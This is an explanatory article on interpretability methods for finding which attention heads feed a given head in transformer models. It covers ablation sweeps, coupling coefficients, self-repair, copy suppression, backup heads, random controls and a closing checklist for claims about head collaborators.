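In one test, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they did not match. Both groups' attention scores came largely from pairs of colour and banana features. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in these heads' queries, the first group attended less to "banana", the second group attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This experiment is similar to the query test described above because it changed only the heads'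 queries and measured their attention, but it changed features instead of an upstream head's output.

A single score can also have several independent sources. In a prompt that repeats "Aunt Mary Sue", one source matched "Mary" with features for the token after "Mary", while another matched features for the names of aunts and uncles.

The main drawback for finding collaborators is that the method identifies features rather than heads. Several heads and MLPs may have contributed to the same feature, so one still has to trace where it came from. The method also explains scores, not attention weights, so someone has to inspect the competing tokens by hand. Rotary embeddings require an adjustment, and when the autoencoder describes the stream poorly, the error terms can hide what matters. Kamath and colleagues couldn't determine how the model identified the correct option in a multiple-choice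 question because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

### What the weights permit

The cheapest check needs no prompts at all. Wang computes a coupling coefficient for every pair of components:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

$W$ is the matrix that turns what the upstream head reads into what it writes. $R$ is $\Omega$ for a link through the keys and $\Omega^\top$ for a link through the query. The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ runs from 0, when the downstream head can't read anything the upstream head writes, to 1, when the upstream head writes in only one direction and the downstream head reads only that direction.

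If the two heads' directions were oriented at random, the average of $C^2$ would be exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this gives a $C$ of about 0.036. Nearly half of all head pairs score significantly above this level, so Wang compares each pair with others the same number of layers apart, which leaves 1,051 links out of 28,512 candidates. Computing the map for GPT-2 small takes 15 seconds.

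For two heads, $C$ is the same composition score that Merullo and colleagues started from, and they found that known pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones. To see why, suppose each head uses 64 equally strong directions, they share one direction, and all the others are at right angles. $C$ is then 1/64, or 0.016, which is below the chance level even though the heads share a perfect channel. Scoring only the shared part of the upstream head raises $C$ to 0.125. A low coefficient for a whole head is therefore weak evidence against a link.

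A high coefficient doesn't show that the model uses the link. The upstream head may write nothing along the shared directions on a given prompt, or may write at a position the downstream head doesn't use. The coefficient also measures only the direct route, so it can't detect a link that passes through other components.

### Comparing these results with a sweep

Most disagreements between these methods and a sweep have a few likely explanations, and each suggests a further test.

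| Effect in the sweep | Other result | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large direct effect through the query or keys | The downstream head reads the upstream head's output | Use a matched patch to find what the output conveys |
| Large | Small direct effect | Another component passes the information on | Hold intermediate components at their clean outputs |
| Small | Large direct effect | Components in between compensate for the ablation | Ablate the upstream head while holding them fixed |
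| Small | Large contribution in a trace | The contribution is constant, or other components compensate | Subtract the mean and trace again |
| Small | High coupling coefficient | These prompts don't use the connection | Try prompts on which the upstream head's output varies more |
| Large | Low coupling coefficient | The channel is narrow, or the effect is mediated | Score single directions, then test the direct effect |

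Compensation also occurs in experiments. In 2024, Franco and Crovella removed signals either from an upstream head's output, where every later component could respond, or only at the downstream head's input. Removing them only at the input sometimes had a larger effect on the logit difference. Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3–10% of all heads to stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", but needed fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention patterns.

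Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they rest on different assumptions. The direct test and the traces both use a single clean run and hold everything between the two heads fixed, so they can be wrong in the same way. A sweep reruns the model, so it can be wrong in different ways. Path patching, the decomposition of the weights and the prompt traces all indicate that L9H9 relies on L8H6, and deleting one direction of L8H6's output measurably changed where L9H9 attended. The evidence for L7H3 is weaker because the same kind of deletion had little effect when the other S-Inhibition Heads were intact.

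## Missed collaborators, false ones and the controls that expose them

L7H3 may have looked unimportant only because the other three S-Inhibition Heads could supply the same information. A sweep can miss a collaborator this way whenever upstream heads can replace each other, because it ablates only one head at a time. It can also falsely identify a collaborator by giving a high rank to a head whose removal disturbs every later layer.

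### How a real dependence can look small

Log-odds reveal collaborators that saturation would hide, but they don't help when another component reacts to the ablation. A backup head that normally writes little may start to supply the missing signal, so the downstream head's scores barely change. This requires something nonlinear between the ablated head and the downstream head, such as the backup head's softmax or an MLP. If two upstream heads simply write the same vector into the downstream head's query, their contributions add (apart from LayerNorm), and ablating either one lowers the log-odds by its share.

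A later component that was opposing the ablated head can also hide the ablation's effect. Suppose a downstream head scores two tokens, and the target's score is 2 points higher than the other's. Head A adds 3 points to that lead. Head B, in a layer between A and the downstream head, reads A's output and subtracts 2. The rest of the model adds 1.

| Intervention | Target's lead | Weight on the target |
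|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.881 |
| Ablate A, so that B has nothing to oppose | 1 | 0.731 |
| Remove A's output only where the downstream head reads it | −1 | 0.269 |
| Ablate B | 4 | 0.982 |

A sweep would give A an effect of 1 point, although the downstream head reads 3 points from it. The sweep would rank B above A.

### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues first noticed it on the sentences about Mary and John. When they ablated the Name Movers, other heads began to copy the right name, and the Negative Name Movers suppressed it less. McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect in 2023 after removing whole layers of a larger model, and named it the Hydra effect.

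Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B. They first calculated each head's direct effect, which is what its output adds by itself to the logit of the correct next token. They then replaced the output with one from unrelated text and ran the model again. If no later component reacted, the logit would change by exactly the change in the direct effect. Any difference is self-repair:

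$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of all these models showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that the model sometimes did better without the head. Part of it came from the final LayerNorm, which scales up what remains when an ablation shrinks the residual stream vector. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this restores about 30% of a head's direct effect. When they mean-ablated one Pythia-160M head, the vector shrank on 98.75% of the tokens they examined, and zero ablation shrank it on all of them. They therefore advise against zero ablation and suggest freezing LayerNorm or using path patching.

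These results describe the model's output, and Rushing and Nanda say it is unclear how far they extend to other measures of what a head does. A sweep stops at the downstream head's attention pattern, so only components between the two heads can hide an effect from it, not those in later layers. Heads in neighbouring layers have only one MLP layer and LayerNorm between them, whereas an upstream head in layer 0 and a downstream head in layer 9 have eight layers of attention heads between them. Hidden collaborators are therefore mainly a concern among heads far below the downstream head.

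### Copy suppression

Some self-repair comes from heads that depend on each other but have opposite effects on the output. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7, a Negative Name Mover in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has just occurred. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In a sample from the 5% of predictions that L10H7 affected most, 80% fitted this description.

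Where L10H7 attends therefore depends on what earlier heads have predicted. In the sentence about Mary and John, L9H6 and L9H9 raise Mary's logit, which causes L10H7 to attend to Mary. Both are collaborators of L10H7, although it partly cancels their effect on the logit. The third Name Mover, L10H0, cannot affect L10H7 because they are in the same layer, but it can affect L11H10, the other Negative Name Mover.

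Backup heads copy names, but the Name Movers' output makes them attend less to a name, whereas it makes L10H7 attend more. Ablating the Name Movers should therefore make L10H7 attend less to Mary and the backup heads attend more. Both changes restore some of the logit Mary lost. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair on this task.

McDougall and colleagues worked out these attention effects by multiplying the heads' weight matrices together, and the 39% refers to contributions to the output. A sweep with L10H7 as the downstream head would measure the attention directly. It might rank L9H9 high even where L9H9's output score is low, because the change in L10H7's attention is one reason the output recovers.

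The two suppressing heads are linked in a similar way. When L10H7 lowers a prediction, L11H10 has less left to suppress, so ablating L10H7 often makes L11H10 suppress more. Up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the model's loss passed through L11H10.

### Backup heads and counterweights

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads by ablating the Name Movers they replace and then checking which heads had grown in importance. In the intact model, the backup head L10H6 contributed 0.07 directly to the difference between the two names' logits. After the ablation it contributed 0.21, while a randomly chosen head stayed near zero, at 0.01.

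*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information in Pythia-410M, one after another. As more heads went, the backup response grew and copy suppression fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct path from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so the loss probably affects the backup heads through other components. A test of the direct path alone would miss that dependence.

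*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that these components already oppose each other in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases this opposition, as with head B above, rather than causing the model to repair anything. On the task about Mary and John, all seven heads that fitted this account were such counterweights. L10H6 seems different, because its contribution was already positive before the ablation and then tripled.

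The disagreement matters for a sweep. A counterweight is active in the intact model, so ablating it alone changes the later head's attention pattern, but ablating a dormant backup head has little or no effect until another head has been ablated.

### Ablating pairs and growing groups

To find heads that cover for each other, one ablates them together and compares the result with their separate effects:

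$$\text{interaction}(A, B) = \text{effect}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{effect}(A) - \text{effect}(B)$$

The table shows four simple cases, with effects measured as drops in log-odds.

| Relation between A and B | A alone | B alone | Both | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes separately | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B takes over completely when A is ablated | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B takes over half of A's role | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
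| A acts only through B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If ablating two heads together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, this suggests that the heads can replace each other. A joint effect smaller than the sum suggests that they form a chain, or that the downstream head needs both at once.

The comparison should use log-odds, because saturation of the attention weight can look like redundancy between heads. In the earlier example with a score of 10, removing all three heads together lowered the attention weight by far more than the sum of the drops from removing each head alone, although no head was compensating for the loss of another.

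A downstream head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small has 60 upstream heads and therefore 1,770 pairs. Testing them all takes about 30 times as many runs as the ordinary sweep, which is feasible for a model of this size. With 500 upstream heads there are 124,750 pairs, and it is more practical to grow a group:

1. Ablate the top-ranked head from the first sweep and keep it ablated.
2. Sweep over the remaining heads, measuring how much each one adds to the effect.
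3. Compare this with each head's effect in the first sweep. A head whose effect has grown may be a backup.
4. Add the head with the largest new effect to the group and repeat.

Each round takes about as much compute as one sweep. The method can still miss two heads that replace each other completely, because neither stands out in the first sweep. Ablating all the heads in a layer, or a random half of the upstream heads, can reveal such pairs. If the pattern changes far more than expected from the single-head effects, the next step is to split the group and test the parts.

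*Spectral Probe-Circuits* gives an example from a 51-million-parameter model that had learned to recall a code word. Zeroing four first-layer heads one at a time lowered its 84.3% accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 percentage points, which add up to 36.6. Zeroing all four together lowered it by 69.2 points. Zeroing four other heads in that layer had almost no effect. Accuracy isn't a linear scale, so some of the difference between 36.6 and 69.2 may come from the measure itself.

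How much heads overlap varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested vision-language models on images that conflict with prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed many of the model's answers, and for 85.5% of those answers, ablating one head alone was never enough. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Even where the effect was spread across heads, ablating a single head lowered the original answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, a contribution that counting only changed answers would have missed.

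Overlap can also vary between tasks in the same model. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) zeroed groups of heads linked to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. For one kind of sycophancy, the joint effect of the top ten heads was 0.963 times the sum of their single effects. For two other kinds, it was 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum.

### Groups that support copying

Wang tested much larger groups. Each model's heads had been sorted by coupling coefficient into communities with closely connected weights. Wang replaced the outputs of the heads in the community with most of the induction heads with their means, pooled over all positions. The test text was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Without ablation, GPT-2 small's loss fell from 12.61 nats on the first block to 0.21 on the second, a copying gain of 12.40. The table shows the percentage of this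 gain that each ablation destroyed. The controls are medians over five random sets with as many heads as the community.

| Model | Five induction heads | Rest of the community | Whole community | Random heads, same layers | Random heads, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
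| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

Ablating the five heads with the strongest induction attention never stopped the copying, and in the two larger GPT-2 models it hardly mattered. Ablating the community destroyed most or all of the gain in every model. (A figure above 100% means that the model predicted the copy worse than the original.)

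Single effects were also badly misleading in GPT-2 small. Ablating the previous-token head L4H11 destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and ablating the 24 community members that were neither L4H11 nor induction heads destroyed 13.5%. Ablating all 25 together destroyed 72.9%. The 13.5% would not have been convincing alone, because one random set of 24 heads destroyed 36.1%. For the group of 25, no random set destroyed more than 3.5%.

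Wang measured loss, not attention, so the table doesn't show whether the induction heads' attention patterns changed. Recording those patterns while ablating the same 25 heads would show whether the induction heads stop attending to the token after the earlier occurrence.

Larger groups don't always isolate a function, however. In their study of why Laya follows an option's name instead of its description, Khan and colleagues mean-ablated 448 heads one at a time and found none that was responsible alone. The ten strongest heads supplied only 29% of the summed positive effect. The researchers ranked the heads on two sets of questions and tested growing groups on two others:

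| Heads ablated | Follows the name, top-ranked heads | Follows the name, random heads | Accuracy with correct names, top-ranked heads | Accuracy with correct names, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% | 90.2% |
| 20 | 65.0% | 72.5% | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| 40 | 40.6% | 70.0% | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| 80 | 29.4% | 66.8% | 41.9% | 85.2% |

The top-ranked heads clearly matter more than random ones, but ablating enough of them to suppress most of the behavior also leaves the model unable to do the task. Blocking attention from each option's marker to its name in four layers worked much better, reducing name-following to 19.4% and leaving accuracy at 90.0%. The information passes through a small set of token-to-token connections, but many heads seem to carry it.

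### What a random control must match

Ablating a group of 30 heads may have a large effect simply because so many heads are ablated at once. The usual control is to ablate random heads from outside the group, with the same number in each layer.

No such control was available for Pythia-2.8B, because the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads and more than half of the heads in 17 layers. A control matched by layer had to include 222 members of the community. It destroyed 90.5% of the copying gain, but because of the overlap, this result reveals little about the other heads in those layers. The control without a layer constraint used 443 of the 581 heads outside the community and destroyed 2.9%. Most heads outside the community can therefore be removed with little harm to copying, but the comparison doesn't separate the community's role from that of the layers it occupies. In GPT-Neo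 both controls caused severe damage, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* ablated groups of eight or nine previous-token heads in three models. It replaced their outputs with zeros and measured how often the model completed a repeated pair of random tokens:

| Model | Intact | Previous-token heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
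| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The effect is in the direction expected if induction depends on these heads, but the baselines are very low. OLMo 1B completed only about 20 of the 2,000 sequences correctly before ablation. In OLMoE, ablating random heads lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and ablating the previous-token heads lowered it by 4.5, so most of the drop wasn't specific to the chosen heads. The same control figures also appear for the ablation of three or four induction heads, so the controls were probably matched to those smaller groups. Ablating eight or nine random heads might have lowered accuracy more.

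A single random set can mislead in either direction. In another test on Pythia 1B, one random set raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%, while eight more sets averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. An arbitrary group would beat all of five random sets one time in six, and all of ten sets one time in eleven. It takes 19 sets to bring that chance down to one in twenty.

### Whether attention patterns predict a head's role

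The evidence is mostly against shortening a sweep by testing only the heads whose attention looks relevant. Among Khan and colleagues' 448 heads, a head's attention to an option's name had a rank correlation of 0.01 with the effect of ablating that head.

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, a follow-up to *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested the assumption using mean ablation across four tasks and three models. For each task, Xu chose small groups of heads by where they attended, ablated each group and, for many of them, compared the result with that of ablating ten random sets of heads from the same layers. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the most damaging group to ablate was different in each model: the previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, heads with the S-Inhibition pattern in OLMo 1B and heads with the Name Mover pattern in OLMoE. In Pythia 1B, ablating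 the heads that looked like Name Movers *raised* accuracy by 7 points.

Xu distinguishes five outcomes:

- a primary cause, whose ablation does the most damage;
- a secondary cause, which does less but still clearly more than random heads;
- a correlate, which attends as expected but isn't needed;
- an interferer, whose removal helps;
- a null result, no different from random heads.

The clearest case of heads interfering with a task came when Pythia 1B had to recall which of two people lived in which city. Ablating five heads that attended to the right city raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of them attended mainly to the first token, though, and Xu thinks their usual output was disrupting the task. When Xu excluded such heads and ablated the next five instead, accuracy fell by 16.2 points. The same filter failed in OLMo 1B because it excluded the heads that mattered.

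Ablating heads as a group can also hide opposite effects. Of the five heads Xu first chose in OLMo 1B, ablating three of them one at a time lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points, while ablating another raised it by 13. If the heads in a group shift a downstream head's attention in opposite directions, ablating them together could have no net effect.

All of these tests scored the output, so they could miss a head that changes where a later head attends without affecting the answer. Attention patterns can also be useful within a family of heads that researchers already understand. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, attention to the right name separated known backup heads from others with a score of 0.96, where guessing gives 0.5. A first sweep should still test every upstream head.

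### Early heads and chance findings

Heads in the first layers often rank high because so much depends on them. Xu found this in OLMo 1B on a task of continuing sequences such as the days of the week. Ablating five selected heads in layer 0 lowered accuracy by 81 points, but ablating five random heads in the same layer still lowered it by 57.5 points on average. Same-layer controls are therefore weak in layer 0, because removing almost any five heads lowers accuracy severely.

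If every later head uses an early head's output to identify names, the early head is a real collaborator of each one, but it has no special connection with the chosen downstream head. The same run can test for this if it also records the attention patterns of the other heads in the downstream head's layer. If the ablation moves 0.30 of the downstream head's attention and a median of 0.28 for the other heads, the effect isn't specific to the downstream head.

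To test whether the effect comes from losing information or from general disturbance, one can leave the upstream head's output in place and add a random vector with the same norm as the change mean ablation makes. If such vectors change the downstream head's attention pattern just as much, the sweep has shown only that the head is sensitive to disturbance.

Testing many heads also produces chance findings. At the 5% significance level, 60 heads with no effect would yield three false positives on average, and 1,770 pairs would yield about 88. A standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

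$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then keeps the first $k$ results. With $q = 0.05$, at most about 5% of them should be false on average.

When the effect is a distance between patterns, which is almost never zero, it is more informative to compare each head with the typical upstream head. Wang uses a robust score of this kind to select unusually strong connections between weights, and it works equally well for the effects $e_u$ in a sweep:

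$$z_u = \frac{e_u - \text{median}(e)}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(e)}$$

MAD is the median distance of the effects from their median, and the constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. If the median effect is 0.005 and the MAD is 0.004, a head with an effect of 0.05 scores 7.6. A few very strong heads barely change the median or the MAD, so they don't hide each other as they could if the score used the mean and standard deviation.

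Random controls don't remove the need for such corrections. Xu uses them to answer the objection that trying several groups until one has a large effect is a fishing expedition. They show that a group matters more than arbitrary heads in its layers. But picking the best of four groups tends to exaggerate its effect, so that group also needs a test on fresh prompts.

### A checklist for a claimed collaborator

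1. **Measure:** The researchers let the model recompute the later head's attention and recorded it, instead of relying on accuracy or loss.
2. **Baseline:** The later head clearly showed the attention in question before the ablation.
3. **Replacement:** The effect appears with means from more than one suitable dataset, and doesn't depend on replacing the output with zeros.
4. **Fresh prompts:** The effect holds on prompts that played no part in choosing the head.
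5. **Number of tests:** The effect stands out from those of the other upstream heads after a correction for how many heads or groups the researchers tried.
6. **Specificity:** The ablation changes this head's pattern more than its neighbours' patterns, and more than random vectors of the same length do.
7. **Group controls:** A claim about a group includes at least 19 random groups of the same size, from the same layers and without shared members, and reports their spread.
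8. **Redundancy:** A claim that a head does *not* matter includes ablations of that head together with others, and compares joint and single effects in log-odds.
9. **Route:** A claim that the later head reads the earlier one directly includes a test that holds the components between them fixed.
10. **Content:** A claim about what the earlier head supplies includes a matched patch that moves the later head's attention as predicted, and a control patch that doesn't.
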